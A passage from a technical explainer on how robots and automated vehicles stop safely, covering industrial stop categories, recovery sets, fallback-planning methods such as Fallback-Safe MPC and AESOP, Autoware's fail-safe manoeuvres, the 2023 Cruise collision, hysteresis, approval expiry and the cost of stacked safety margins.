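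Standards for industrial robots classify stops by purpose instead. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing the red button, and the stop must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop is usually automatic. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial data exchange, cites a 2011 requirement that every robot have a protective stop to which external protective devices can connect. One such device is a light curtain, which detects a person crossing its beams. In monitored standstill, the motors stay on after the arm stops, while a safety function checks that the arm isn't moving. Any movement normally triggers a power cut. The closest industrial equivalent to an action gate halting a robot is a protective stop followed by monitored standstill.

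The current edition of the main standard, ISO 10218-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*), dates from February 2025. It has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops, for monitored standstill, and for limits on stopping time and distance. A 2021 draft, ISO's *Robotics*, already listed category 2 stops among its revisions, but had no separate clause for monitored standstill and treated stopping performance as an optional feature. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011.

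The European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), matches the protective stop to the "operational stop" in the EU's Machinery Directive. An operational stop leaves the power on, and the directive requires the machine to monitor and maintain the stop. This implies a protective stop can be category 2 if a safety function monitors the arm. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 editions became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume that it meets the directive's matching requirements. The companion standard for installed robots, ISO 10218-2, always requires an emergency stop, according to Mitsubishi Electric. It requires monitored standstill only in some situations, such as when people share the robot's workspace.

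None of this applies to a kitchen robot, because ISO 10218-1 excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. The categories still help a gate's designer decide what a halt command will do to the motors.

### When stopping does harm

Under the expected-loss rule, halting may be a poor choice for an arm holding a hot pan, and the risk depends on the stop category. A category 0 stop cuts power, so the arm may sag before its brakes grip, and some grippers lose their hold. A category 2 stop keeps the pan level but leaves it in the air, perhaps within a child's reach. A stopped arm can also pin somebody against the counter, which is one reason ISO 10218-1 has a clause on moving a robot without drive power.

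A car that stops in traffic may be hit from behind. Automated vehicles therefore aim for a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a suitable place. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems*, a proposed international standard, defines five types of minimal risk manoeuvre for reaching that state. The car can brake without steering, stop within its own lane, stop in an adjacent lane, stop on the shoulder, or stop in a parking lane. The later types usually leave the car in a better place but require more driving from a system that may already be failing. The first part of the standard sets performance requirements only for the two simplest types and doesn't cover how the car detects a failure and decides to begin the manoeuvre.

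Cutting power to a humanoid that balances on two legs can cause an accident, because the robot falls over and may land on the person who pressed the stop button. It would be better for the robot to crouch or sit down before the power goes off, much like a category 1 stop. But its balance controller would have to keep working until the robot was down, so the stop would depend on some of the software that might have failed.

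Standards for robots that need power to stay balanced are unfinished. According to BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It was a working draft in June 2025, when ISO listed it as *Robotics — Part 1*, and by June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation. The committee draft, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged and wheeled robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It excludes robots steered entirely by an operator and robots in homes, including humanoids.

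### Recovery sets

A safe stop needs a suitable final state and a way to reach it. In Simplex, the recovery set contains the states in which a trusted controller can keep the system safe. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* also requires the fallback to use only sensors that still work after the robot's perception has failed.

Let x be the robot's true state, g(x) what the trusted sensors measure, and π the recovery policy, which turns those measurements into a command. Let w stand for disturbances such as wind, and f for the rule that gives the next state. A set R of safe states is a recovery set if

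f(x, π(g(x)), w) is in R for every x in R and every permitted w.

Once the robot is in R, it can stay there without knowing its full state. For a drone that has landed in a field, the recovery policy is to leave the motors off. A road does not belong in R, because landing there is dangerous.

R can include states in which the robot is moving. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the ground-collision avoidance system that Hobbs and colleagues describe recovers by rolling level and climbing.

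### How Fallback-Safe MPC keeps a way out

Model predictive control (MPC) replans a short sequence of commands at every step, as a predictive filter does. Fallback-Safe MPC adds a second plan for the possibility that perception is about to fail:

1. The designer sets a limit on the perception error that counts as normal, such as 10 cm.
2. At each step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback may use only the trusted sensors, and it must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. It must stay safe on the way for every permitted disturbance and every perception error within the limit.
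3. Both plans have to start with the same command. The robot executes it, so the rest of the fallback plan is still available one step later.
4. If the monitor raises no alarm, the controller makes two new plans. If the monitor raises one, the robot follows the stored fallback to the recovery set and then switches to the recovery policy.

The requirement for a shared first command is what restricts normal motion. Suppose a wheeled robot's camera puts a staircase 0.5 m ahead, with an error of up to 0.1 m. The robot can brake at 1 m/s² and plans every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case the stairs are 0.4 m away, and the robot travels for one more period before it starts to brake. Its speed v must therefore satisfy

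0.1v + v²/2 ≤ 0.4,

which gives a maximum of 0.8 m/s. The robot has to keep to this speed even while the camera works perfectly. If the designer allowed an error of 0.3 m, the maximum would fall to about 0.54 m/s. A tighter error limit permits faster driving, but the monitor then has to trigger the fallback more often.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone developed Fallback-Safe MPC and tested it only in simulation. In one test, a drone's camera failed while the drone was using it to land. With Fallback-Safe MPC, the drone broke off the landing and flew up into open space. With an ordinary controller that assumed the camera would keep working, it crashed into the ground.

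In another test, a drone had to cross a strip of unsafe ground, such as a busy road, with safe landing areas on both sides. It slowed down, kept a landing on the near side possible, and switched to the far side only once it had found a plan that would get it across. A comparison controller looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, too late to keep the drone from landing on the unsafe strip. These tests show why the robot has to prepare before the fault, but both gave Fallback-Safe MPC a perfect monitor.

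The third test used a realistic monitor. A simulated aircraft taxied along a runway and had to stay within 6 m of the centre line. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. The researchers had trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. In a demonstration without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

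The fallback was to brake to a stop, which needed only the speed sensors. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers recorded 100 simulated runs in which the network's true errors were known. They then applied conformal prediction, which KnowNo also uses to decide when a planner should ask for help. If the calibration runs contain n perception faults, the probability of missing a new fault is at most δ + 1/(n + 1), where the designer chooses δ. Keeping this probability to 5% therefore requires at least 20 recorded faults, because with 19 or fewer the monitor can meet the limit only by always raising the alarm.

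In 900 test runs, the rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even with the limit at 5%. With the limit at 10%, the researchers observed no safety violations. Over 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have failed.

As with KnowNo, the guarantee covers only conditions like those in the calibration runs, and it assumes the trusted sensors are always accurate. The test also counts any stop on the runway as safe. At a real airport, another aircraft might be about to land there, so the recovery set would have to exclude parts of the runway or include a way to clear them.

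*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that respond once a problem is known from methods that prepare for several possible outcomes. With the second kind, a car approaching a junction can follow a path that keeps both stopping and continuing possible until it is clear whether another driver will turn. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues find that designers usually handle internal faults with the first kind. Fallback-Safe MPC combines the two by waiting for an alarm but planning each step as if the alarm could come next.

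### Autoware's stop behaviours

Autoware, an open-source software package for automated driving, has a more conventional fallback system. When it detects an abnormality, it replaces the normal driving command with one from a minimal risk manoeuvre. Autoware's *Fail-safe* documentation describes three:

- **Comfortable stop** brings the vehicle to a quick stop at a comfortable deceleration.
- **Pull over** moves the vehicle to the side of the road before stopping.
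- **Emergency stop** brakes as hard as possible.

A car that brakes gently can need much more distance to stop than one that brakes hard. From 10 m/s, a car that slows by 2 m/s each second needs 25 m, and one that slows by 8 m/s each second needs about 6 m.

By default, Autoware can begin with a comfortable stop, a pull-over or an emergency stop, and it can change from either of the first two to an emergency stop but not back. The vehicle can therefore still brake hard if the situation gets worse during a gentler manoeuvre, but a brief improvement in a faulty sensor's readings can't make it switch out of an emergency stop. According to the documentation, suitable transitions depend on the service, so an operator may need different ones.

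Autoware's standard launch configuration disables the pull-over manoeuvre and uses only the comfortable and emergency stops, so the vehicle stops on the road instead of moving to its edge. An operator who wants the vehicle to leave the traffic lane has to enable pull over and make sure it works.

According to Autoware's *mrm_handler* documentation from November 2025, the component that selects the manoeuvre runs ten times a second by default. If it receives no messages about the available driving modes for more than half a second, it orders an emergency stop. Treating missing messages as a fault is the right default for a safety mechanism.

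The same component uses its position data only to check whether the vehicle has stopped. Autoware reports a successful manoeuvre as "a safe condition", but none of the component's inputs describes the place where the vehicle stopped, so a car standing on a level crossing would probably count as a success. The operator has to prevent that in another way, such as restricting the routes or adding a check before the vehicle enters a crossing.

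### The Cruise collision

An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can cause harm. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending the company's permits.

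Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. In its report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Cruise explained that the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should have remained stationary, after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the accident for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car stopped for the second time because it treated a difference between its wheel speeds as a fault, and it had not recognised that it was dragging someone.

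Clearing the lane is often sensible after a minor side impact. The decision to pull over relied on an incorrect classification of the collision and a false assumption that the car could move without hurting anyone. The car had no reliable information about the space beneath it, so detecting nothing there was poor evidence that the space was empty.

By the logic of recovery sets, the car should have chosen a fallback that needed only information it could still trust. Unlike moving, staying still didn't require it to know where the pedestrian was. Other traffic may hit a stationary car, and the car may block an ambulance. But after an impact, a vehicle still shouldn't move without positive evidence that the space around and under it is clear, and a person may have to supply that evidence.

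Autoware's default transitions would not have let a car change from an emergency stop to a pull-over. A similar accident could still have happened, because Autoware can return to normal driving once it no longer detects an abnormality. The conditions for releasing a stop therefore matter as much as the choice of manoeuvre.

### Who may release a stop

In the November 2025 settings, Autoware can return to normal by itself only if the emergency has lasted no more than five seconds. An operator can also switch off automatic recovery. Other applications can request a stop too, and each request stays in force until its sender cancels it, so one application cannot release another's stop.

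Machinery rules put a person in charge after an emergency stop. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, releasing the stop button must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. ISO 10218-1 has a separate clause on restart interlocks and resets. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, a 2023 article by KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety standards, describes the draft's strict rule for portable controls. Any device that can start a robot's motion, even a phone or tablet, needs an emergency stop and a three-stage enabling button, so an ordinary app with a "resume" button would not comply. Such enabling buttons typically allow motion only while the user holds them in the middle position, so letting go or squeezing in panic stops the robot.

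A household robot needs a less demanding procedure for routine stops, so that its owner doesn't have to restart it by hand every time. If the robot stopped because a hand was near the arm, it can reasonably resume by itself once the hand is gone. After a collision, a person should look at the scene before the robot resumes. After a sensor fault, the sensor should pass a test before the robot relies on it again. The planner should not be able to release any of these stops, because it may have caused the problem.

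Before resuming, the robot must observe the scene again and check what it is holding, as well as checking the original cause of the stop. During a 30-second stop, the owner may have moved the mug or put a phone where it stood. The remaining plan should go through the decision gate again, since the gate approved it for the scene as it was before the stop. A VLA should discard any movements left over from before the stop and compute new ones.

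Fallback-Safe MPC avoids these questions because it cannot switch back to normal operation after a fault, a limitation that Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. That is acceptable for an aircraft that has braked on a taxiway and can wait for a crew, but a delivery drone that lands whenever glare briefly blinds its camera would need a way to resume its flight.

### Preventing rapid switching

A robot that can resume by itself may switch between stopping and moving several times a second. Suppose an arm stops when a person is less than 1 m away and resumes as soon as they are farther away. The person stands at exactly 1 m, and the sensor takes ten readings a second with a typical error of 5 cm. If the errors are independent, about half the readings fall on each side of the limit, so the arm starts or stops about five times a second. This wears out the motors and makes the arm's movements hard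 to predict.

The remedy is hysteresis, or separate thresholds for stopping and resuming, like the extra margin in the Simplex version by Mehmood and colleagues. If the arm stops below 1 m but resumes only above 1.3 m, a sensor error would have to be six times the typical size to restart it while the person stands still. The designer can also require the distance to stay above 1.3 m for a second or two, which protects against a single bad reading. With either measure, the robot sometimes waits when it could already move safely.

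*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a wheeled robot designed for parcel delivery, which had to stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement. A neural network trained on demonstrations normally steered the robot, with several simpler controllers in reserve. For each reserve controller, the researchers calculated in advance the positions and headings from which that controller could bring the robot back safely.

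As in Simplex, the software rejects a command from the network if no reserve controller could recover from the state it would lead to. It then hands control to the last controller that it had confirmed could recover the robot. The network gets control back only when

V(x) ≤ α·c.

Here V(x) measures how far the robot's position and heading are from the path, c marks the edge of a smaller region around the path in which the reserve controller is proven to be stable, and α is a number between 0 and 1. V grows with the square of the error, so with α at 0.64 the robot has to enter a region 80% as wide as the one c defines. The reserve controller therefore takes over only after the robot has drifted quite far, and it keeps control until the robot is much closer to the path.

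Switching between the reserve controllers could cause the same problem, so the software switches only to a controller with a shorter maximum recovery time, which limits the number of switches in each recovery. Jäger and colleagues report that the system kept the robot safe when they injected faults in experiments, including some on a physical robot. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than 10% of the control period.

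Hysteresis prevents switching caused by small fluctuations, but it can't correct a controller that keeps making the same mistake. If the network steers towards the kerb every time it regains control, the robot will still alternate between drifting and recovering, but more slowly. The gate should therefore count releases as well as rejected plans. After several stops with the same cause, it should keep the robot in its safe state until a person has found out why the problem keeps recurring.

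## When the plan review is slower than the robot

A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 1 m during a 2-second plan review and 6 m during a 12-second one. An action gate that runs 50 times a second makes 100 checks during the shorter review and 600 during the longer one, but none of these checks can determine whether the next step makes sense.

Delays of this size are normal for large models. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason about a scene, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds. Newer models judge better but are not clearly faster. In November 2026, Shan and colleagues gave three current models camera views, predicted images and written hazard rules, and a typical answer took 21 to 48 seconds.

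### How AESOP leaves time for a slow answer

Sinha and colleagues designed their system, AESOP, for robots that may not be able to stop and wait, such as a delivery drone in flight. It extends Fallback-Safe MPC, which keeps an escape plan ready at every step but doesn't account for a slow decision about whether to use it.

AESOP needs a record of normal operation. An object detector describes each recorded image in words, and a small language model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In flight, the system works as follows:

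1. At every step, the fast detector compares the embedding of the current scene with the stored ones. It raises an alarm if the scene is less familiar than 95% of the normal observations were.
2. The controller computes a normal plan and several recovery plans. Each recovery plan ends in a different recovery set, such as a field or a car park, within T steps. All the plans start with the same command, and the recovery plans share their first K commands, where K is the longest time the slow model may take.
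3. After an alarm, the controller sends the scene description to a large language model, along with the fallbacks that are still available. It keeps replanning while it waits, but K and T now count down, so every one of those fallbacks stays within reach.
4. The language model either dismisses the anomaly, in which case the drone resumes its task, or chooses a fallback. The drone then commits to that fallback.

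The shared commands keep both the field and the car park within reach while the drone waits for the answer. If it flew towards the field straight away, it might no longer be able to reach the car park when the answer came. In the simulations, K was 1.5 seconds and T was 4 seconds, and the drone typically slowed down and descended during the wait. It slowed down without being programmed to, because a slow drone can still reach more places.

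Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone always stays within its physical limits and always has at least one fallback available. If the language model chooses a fallback, the drone reaches it within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there. They assume that at least one fallback was reachable at the start, that the answer arrives within K steps, and that the motion model is exact. Fallback-Safe MPC, by contrast, allows for disturbances such as wind.

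The theorem helps with an unusual hazard only if the fast detector raises an alarm, and it doesn't guarantee that the language model then chooses correctly. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies when it reasoned step by step. It dismissed the other 11%, and a robot acting on those answers would have continued its task even though the theorem still held.

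### Tests of AESOP

In 500 simulated flights, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. AESOP always reached the fallback chosen by the language model. Fallback-Safe MPC reached it in 23% of flights, and a controller that looked for an escape route only after the model answered reached it in 15%. The comparison put Fallback-Safe MPC at a disadvantage, because it had to continue its normal flight until the model answered, although it was designed to act on the alarm. Still, the result shows that a fallback within reach when the alarm sounds may be out of reach 1.5 seconds later.

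The 100% rate follows from the design, since the simulation satisfied the proof's assumptions. The 1.5-second limit came from another group's measurements of GPT-4. In the researchers' own timing tests, GPT-4 took more than 12 times as long when it reasoned step by step, so the most accurate model they tested would have missed the deadline. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo on a real drone, and AESOP handled a few staged cases correctly. It diverted the drone when another drone occupied the landing spot, and continued the landing when the only unexpected object was a keyboard on the ground.

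The fast detector did well on written scene descriptions. For the air taxi, a model with 110 million parameters took 28 milliseconds and correctly classified 93% of scenes as normal or unusual. GPT-4 classified 86% correctly, but without the large record of normal scenes that the smaller model had. Camera images were harder, which makes the detector the least certain part of the procedure it triggers. On simulated driving scenes, the best text-based detector was 94% accurate with a corrected list of the objects in view, but no more than 70% accurate with the object detector's own output. The simulated images looked unlike the photographs that the object detector had learned from, so a real camera might give better results.

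False alarms also slow the robot down. By design, a 95% threshold flags about one in 20 normal observations as unusual. A drone that checks its surroundings ten times a second might call the slow model often and slow down each time.

The language models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would probably choose better. The planning method works with any model that answers within the deadline K, but if K were 21 to 48 seconds, a drone would have to keep all its fallbacks within reach for that long. Other systems, such as LEASH, use faster checks.

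### When the scene changes after approval

Even if the robot never stops, the scene may change after the gate has approved a plan. Suppose a tray holds only cutlery when the decision gate approves a plan to tip everything on it into the washing-up bowl. By the time the robot picks up the tray three minutes later, the owner has put a phone on it. Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

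One remedy is to let approvals expire. If somebody changes something relevant on the counter once every ten minutes on average, at random times, the chance that an approval is out of date is about 2% after 12 seconds and 33% after four minutes. A four-minute task like the one Figure's robot performed would need several reviews.

An approval's age has to count from when the camera took the picture, because if the review takes 12 seconds, the picture is already 12 seconds old when the verdict arrives. Approvals therefore have to last longer than the review takes. If they expire after 10 seconds and a review takes 12, every approval has expired by the time it arrives, and the robot never moves.

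An approval can also expire when a relevant fact changes. The gate would store the facts it relied on, such as "the tray holds only cutlery", and a fast perception check would compare them with the current scene before each step. RoboSafe's coded conditions could make this comparison, because they run just before a step. The method fails if the gate leaves out the fact that matters, as when a condition checks only for people near the bowl and misses the phone.

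Repeating the full review before every step would be safer but slow. In a 40-step plan, a 12-second review before each step adds eight minutes. Most steps are easy to undo, though. The robot can put a mug back on the counter, but it can't undo tipping a phone into water. If only three steps are irreversible, fresh reviews before those three add 36 seconds. The robot should wait for the verdict somewhere safe, with the tray over the dry counter, not the bowl. The scene can also change during those 12 seconds, so the fast check has to run again just before the robot tips the tray.

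### Margins that grow with the age of a verdict

The action gate often needs an object's type as well as its position, because a robot can pass much closer to a box than to a hand. If a slow model identifies the object, the designer has to choose how far the gate should rely on that label between updates. Treating every object as a person is safe, but it may leave the robot no way past a box on a narrow counter. Relying on the latest label lets the robot pass too close to a hand that has replaced the box since the model's last picture.

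A compromise is to let the margin depend on the age of the label. Let p be the probability the gate assigns to the object being a person. After a verdict, p drifts from its new value p₀ towards a cautious value q:

p = q + (p₀ − q)·e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the camera took the picture, and τ sets how quickly the verdict loses its influence. Suppose the margin is 5 cm for a box and 30 cm for a person, and the gate uses 5 + 25p centimetres in between. With q at 0.8 and τ at 2 seconds, a verdict of "box" that sets p₀ to 0.1 gives these margins:

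| Age of the picture | p | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10 | 7.5 cm |
| 2 s | 0.54 | 19 cm |
| 12 s | 0.80 | 25 cm |

If the review takes 2 seconds, the robot can never use the 7.5 cm margin, because the picture is 2 seconds old when the verdict arrives. A faster model, even one that is no more accurate, therefore lets the robot work closer to harmless objects.

The formula needs a few extra rules. After a verdict of "person", p would drift down towards q even though nobody has seen the person leave, so only a new verdict should reduce the margin. If the tracked shape suddenly jumps or changes size, it may be a different object, and p should go back to q or higher. A growing margin can also reach an arm that is already passing the object, and the gate must then still allow movements that take the arm farther away.

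Age-dependent margins don't correct a wrong verdict. If the model has just mistaken a hand for a box, the margin is at its smallest when a large one is most needed. The smallest margin therefore has to be one the designer would accept next to a hand for a short time.

### What a faster check gives up

The review itself can also be made faster, with some loss of accuracy. Shan and colleagues measured this trade-off in WAtcher. Its robot runs on a world-action model, which generates both motor commands and images of the near future. Before the robot carries out a chunk of 16 commands, the model predicts what the scene will look like afterwards. A separate network with 1.7 million parameters then scores the risk from the current views, the commands and the predicted images.

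The table shows the results for 1,600 action chunks that the robot's own policy proposed, 96 of them hazardous. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazardous chunks caught and the share of safe chunks accepted. The delay is the time to generate the images. Decoding and scoring them takes another 3 milliseconds.

| Images of the outcome | Added delay | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
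| None, current views only | 0 ms | 80.2% |
| Predicted by a separate model of the same size | 31 ms | 83.0% |
| Predicted by the robot's own model | 29 ms | 85.3% |
| Predicted by a much larger model | 640 ms | 87.2% |
| Taken from the simulator | not applicable | 89.9% |

The first 29 milliseconds add 5.1 points, and the next 611 add only 1.9. If a chunk lasts about a second and the robot stands still while it decides, it waits about 11% of the time with the faster check and about 42% with the slower one, so the small model is the better choice here. Even with perfect images, the check would be about ten points short of full accuracy, so faster or better prediction can't solve the whole problem.

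Although the check's balanced accuracy was 85.3%, it caught only 74% of the hazardous chunks. It accepted about 97% of the safe ones, but hazards were so rare that roughly four in ten of its rejections were false alarms.

The check still made the robot safer. In 400 simulated trials, hazardous events occurred in 27.0% of runs without the check, 16.8% with a version that used only the current views, and 10.8% with the predicted images. On a real arm with staged hazards, they fell from 43 of 60 runs to 6. When the check rejects a chunk, the robot backs away by a limited amount and the policy proposes a new one. In simulation, three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop.

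A check like this can't replace the plan review, because it looks only about a second ahead and detects mainly the hazards in its training data. Shan and colleagues tested the small network on tasks it had not been trained on and compared it with GPT-6 Astra, which also received predicted images, rules and examples. GPT-6 Astra caught 43 of 57 hazards and the small network caught 36, but GPT-6 Astra also flagged 27% of the safe chunks, compared with 9% for the small network. GPT-6 Astra's broader knowledge is useful for reviewing a plan, where there may be time to run the slower model.

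### Late and frozen camera images

All these checks depend on a current camera image. If the image freezes, a gate can keep approving the same harmless scene while the real one changes, and a faster gate will only repeat the mistake more often. A timestamp may not reveal the fault, because some software puts a new time on an old image.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the images with the robot's own motion. Joint sensors and recent commands indicate where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should be moving. If the joints have moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old. An unchanged image doesn't signal a problem if the robot is also still.

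If the images lag slightly, ActFovea shifts them to match the gripper's current position, gives them to the VLA and checks the resulting commands before the robot carries them out. It can also reduce the robot's movements or have the VLA compute new commands sooner. If the images appear frozen, it stops the robot.

Yu and colleagues ran the VLA π0 in simulation 2,000 times per condition. When the images were three frames late, the success rate fell from 92.6% to 76.2%, and ActFovea raised it to 86.0%. A simpler safeguard that halted the robot whenever an image was too old or repeated reduced the success rate to zero, because the delay never ended. Approvals that expire too quickly would have the same effect, so an age limit has to allow for the system's normal delay.

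When the images froze, ActFovea brought all 2,000 runs to what the paper calls a timely safe failure, after an average of two more small actions. Without the stopping mechanism, the robot carried out about 259 more. The scoring exaggerates ActFovea's advantage over the simpler safeguard. That safeguard held the robot still in nearly 97% of its decisions, but all its runs counted as unprotected failures because it never formally ended them. Yu and colleagues do not guarantee that the arm avoids collisions once stopped.

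### What to do while a verdict is pending

The simplest option is for the robot to wait for the review. Waiting is safe for an arm holding an empty mug over the counter, but not for one holding a hot pan near a child. The robot should therefore reach a state where it can safely stay before it asks for a review, or keep such a state within reach while it waits, as AESOP does. If there are many reviews, the delays also add up.

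Moving slowly during the review helps only when the review is short. If the robot may travel at most 10 cm before the verdict, it can move at 5 cm/s during a 2-second review but at only 0.8 cm/s during a 12-second one, which is hardly better than standing still. Even a slow robot can also complete a harmful step before the verdict, such as lowering a phone into water.

It is often better to let the robot proceed within tighter limits, doing only what would be acceptable whether the plan is approved or rejected. The kitchen robot could move its empty gripper towards the tray without picking it up, or lift the tray but keep it away from the bowl. The action gate can enforce these limits by shrinking the permitted region, lowering the top speed or blocking commands to open the gripper. The designer has to specify in advance which movements are harmless, and some tasks have few.

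The robot can also save time by having the next step reviewed while it carries out the current one. If each step takes 10 seconds and a review takes 12, starting the review one step ahead leaves a 2-second wait. Starting it two steps ahead removes the wait, but the review is then based on a picture that is 20 seconds old when the step begins. That is acceptable for putting away a mug, but an irreversible step still needs a fresh check.

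Every pending review also needs a deadline, because the network connection may fail and the answer may never come. Sinha and colleagues leave the choice of a fallback after a timeout to future work. In their method, though, every fallback offered to the language model is still reachable when the K steps run out, so the designer can rank the fallbacks in advance and have the robot take the highest-ranked one. A household arm, for example, might put down whatever it is holding on a clear part of the counter. If the verdict arrives after the deadline, the gate should discard it and review the scene again.

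## Sharing caution between the two gates

A robot can be far too cautious even if its designers have set each gate sensibly. Suppose the kitchen robot has to move its 10 cm wide gripper through a 35 cm gap between a kettle and the wall. The camera may misplace either surface by up to 5 cm. If only one component allows for that error, 25 cm remain and the gripper fits easily. But the monitor may pad every object by 5 cm, the decision gate may require another 5 cm of clearance for the same error, and the action gate may add 5 cm more. The gap then loses 15 cm on each side, and no path exists because the remaining 5 cm is too narrow for the gripper.

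Kim and colleagues write that conservatism builds up when each module independently applies its strictest criterion. The decision gate then rejects plans the robot could have carried out safely, the action gate alters commands more than necessary, and the robot stops without good reason, sometimes in the middle of a task.

Margins can also grow too wide when the errors are independent, because the worst cases rarely coincide. Three independent errors of typically 5 cm each combine to a typical error of about 9 cm, not the 15 cm you get by adding them. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) reports a simulation in which a controller that assumed the largest possible drift kept a buffer of at least 0.42 m, while one that estimated the drift as it moved needed only 0.04 m. Worst-case margins can even overlap and close a passage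 completely.

Doubling a safety margin can more than double the number of commands it affects. In the battery-recycling study by Cao and colleagues, a rule that kept the robot's load 20 mm away from each terminal would have rejected 10.9% of the policy's actions. At 40 mm, it would have rejected 41.9%.

### Risk signals that keep their shape

One of the two remedies that Kim and colleagues propose concerns the signal that the monitors send to the gates. A single confidence score indicates that something is uncertain but not where or in which direction, so a gate can only stop the robot or apply the same caution everywhere.

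Their example is a warehouse robot that has to pick up an object in poor light. The monitor outputs an ellipsoid, instead of a low score, to describe how far the object may be from its estimated position in each direction. The action gate then keeps a margin of 8 cm along the ellipsoid's long axis and 2 cm along a short one. At 45 degrees to these axes, the margin is √((8² + 2²)/2), or about 5.8 cm. Seen from above, a uniform 8 cm margin around a point covers about 201 cm², while an ellipse with these margins covers about 50 cm². A shelf post 4 cm away along the short axis would therefore block the grasp under the uniform margin but not under the ellipsoid.

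The ellipsoid describes only where the object is, so the signal needs a separate entry for doubt about what the object is.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how a signal with too little detail affects a filter. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze containing a block that only the camera can detect. One filter used the planner's compressed summary of the camera image and motion data, while another used a summary from a separate network trained only to predict safety. The researchers calibrated both filters to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

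To test whether the summaries included the block, they built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's summary gave the same verdict on both scenes in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the separate summary gave the right verdict on both scenes in 86% of pairs.

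| | Filter on the planner's summary | Filter on the separate summary |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| Episodes in which the filter stopped the planner | 61% | 22% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. The more detailed signal therefore removed most of the danger with almost no loss in task performance, although the cruder filter led to fewer wall contacts because it stopped the ball so often.

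Mootz and colleagues also prove a lower limit on this kind of caution. They group similar situations and actions, and consider a filter that must accept or reject each group as a whole. To accept no hazardous action in the data, it must reject every safe action that shares a group with a hazardous one. That was at least 96% of the safe actions for the planner's summary and at most 46% for the separate one. The trained filters did better because they could distinguish cases within a group, but no filter can recover information missing entirely from its input.

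The results from battery recycling are less favourable to detailed signals, because the choice of rule barely mattered in the main comparison by Cao and colleagues. The shape of the forbidden region did matter when the battery was at fixed positions. Task success was 60% with the rule that matched the actual hazard and 37% with the best single keep-out region, at a similar hazard rate. A crude shape with a carefully tuned margin may be good enough for a fixed workstation, but nobody can tune the margin in advance for each scene in a kitchen, where the objects and their positions keep changing.

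### Turning meaning into motion limits

A risk signal can also carry a judgement about meaning, if software translates it into limits that the action gate can enforce. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built such a translation for a robot arm. Before the arm moves, a language model receives the name of the object in the gripper and a list of the objects nearby. Its answers produce three kinds of limit:

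- If water must not pass above a laptop, the software extends the laptop's shape upwards to the top of the workspace and treats the whole column as an obstacle.
- If the robot should be careful near an object, the filter reduces the permitted approach speed. In one demonstration, the limit fell to a quarter of its usual value at the same distance from the boundary.
- If the object must stay upright, the filter adds a penalty for rotating the gripper.

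All of these go into one barrier-function filter, along with the ordinary collision limits. The filter runs 45 times a second, so it applies the language model's judgements at the speed of the action gate, even though the model is slow to produce them. With an empty gripper or a dry sponge, the arm could move freely above the laptop.

Brunke and colleagues had a person control the arm for 40 trajectories per method. A filter that checked only for collisions let the arm break a limit in up to 65% of the time steps, depending on the scene and the object. With the semantic filter, there were no violations. These trials tested how well the filter enforced the limits it received, not whether those limits were the right ones. In a separate test, the language model, GPT-4o, found 99% of the limits that people had marked as necessary, but only 60% of the limits it proposed were on their list. The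 rest would add detours for no benefit. The scenes tested were static, and a moving child would need a limit that moves too.

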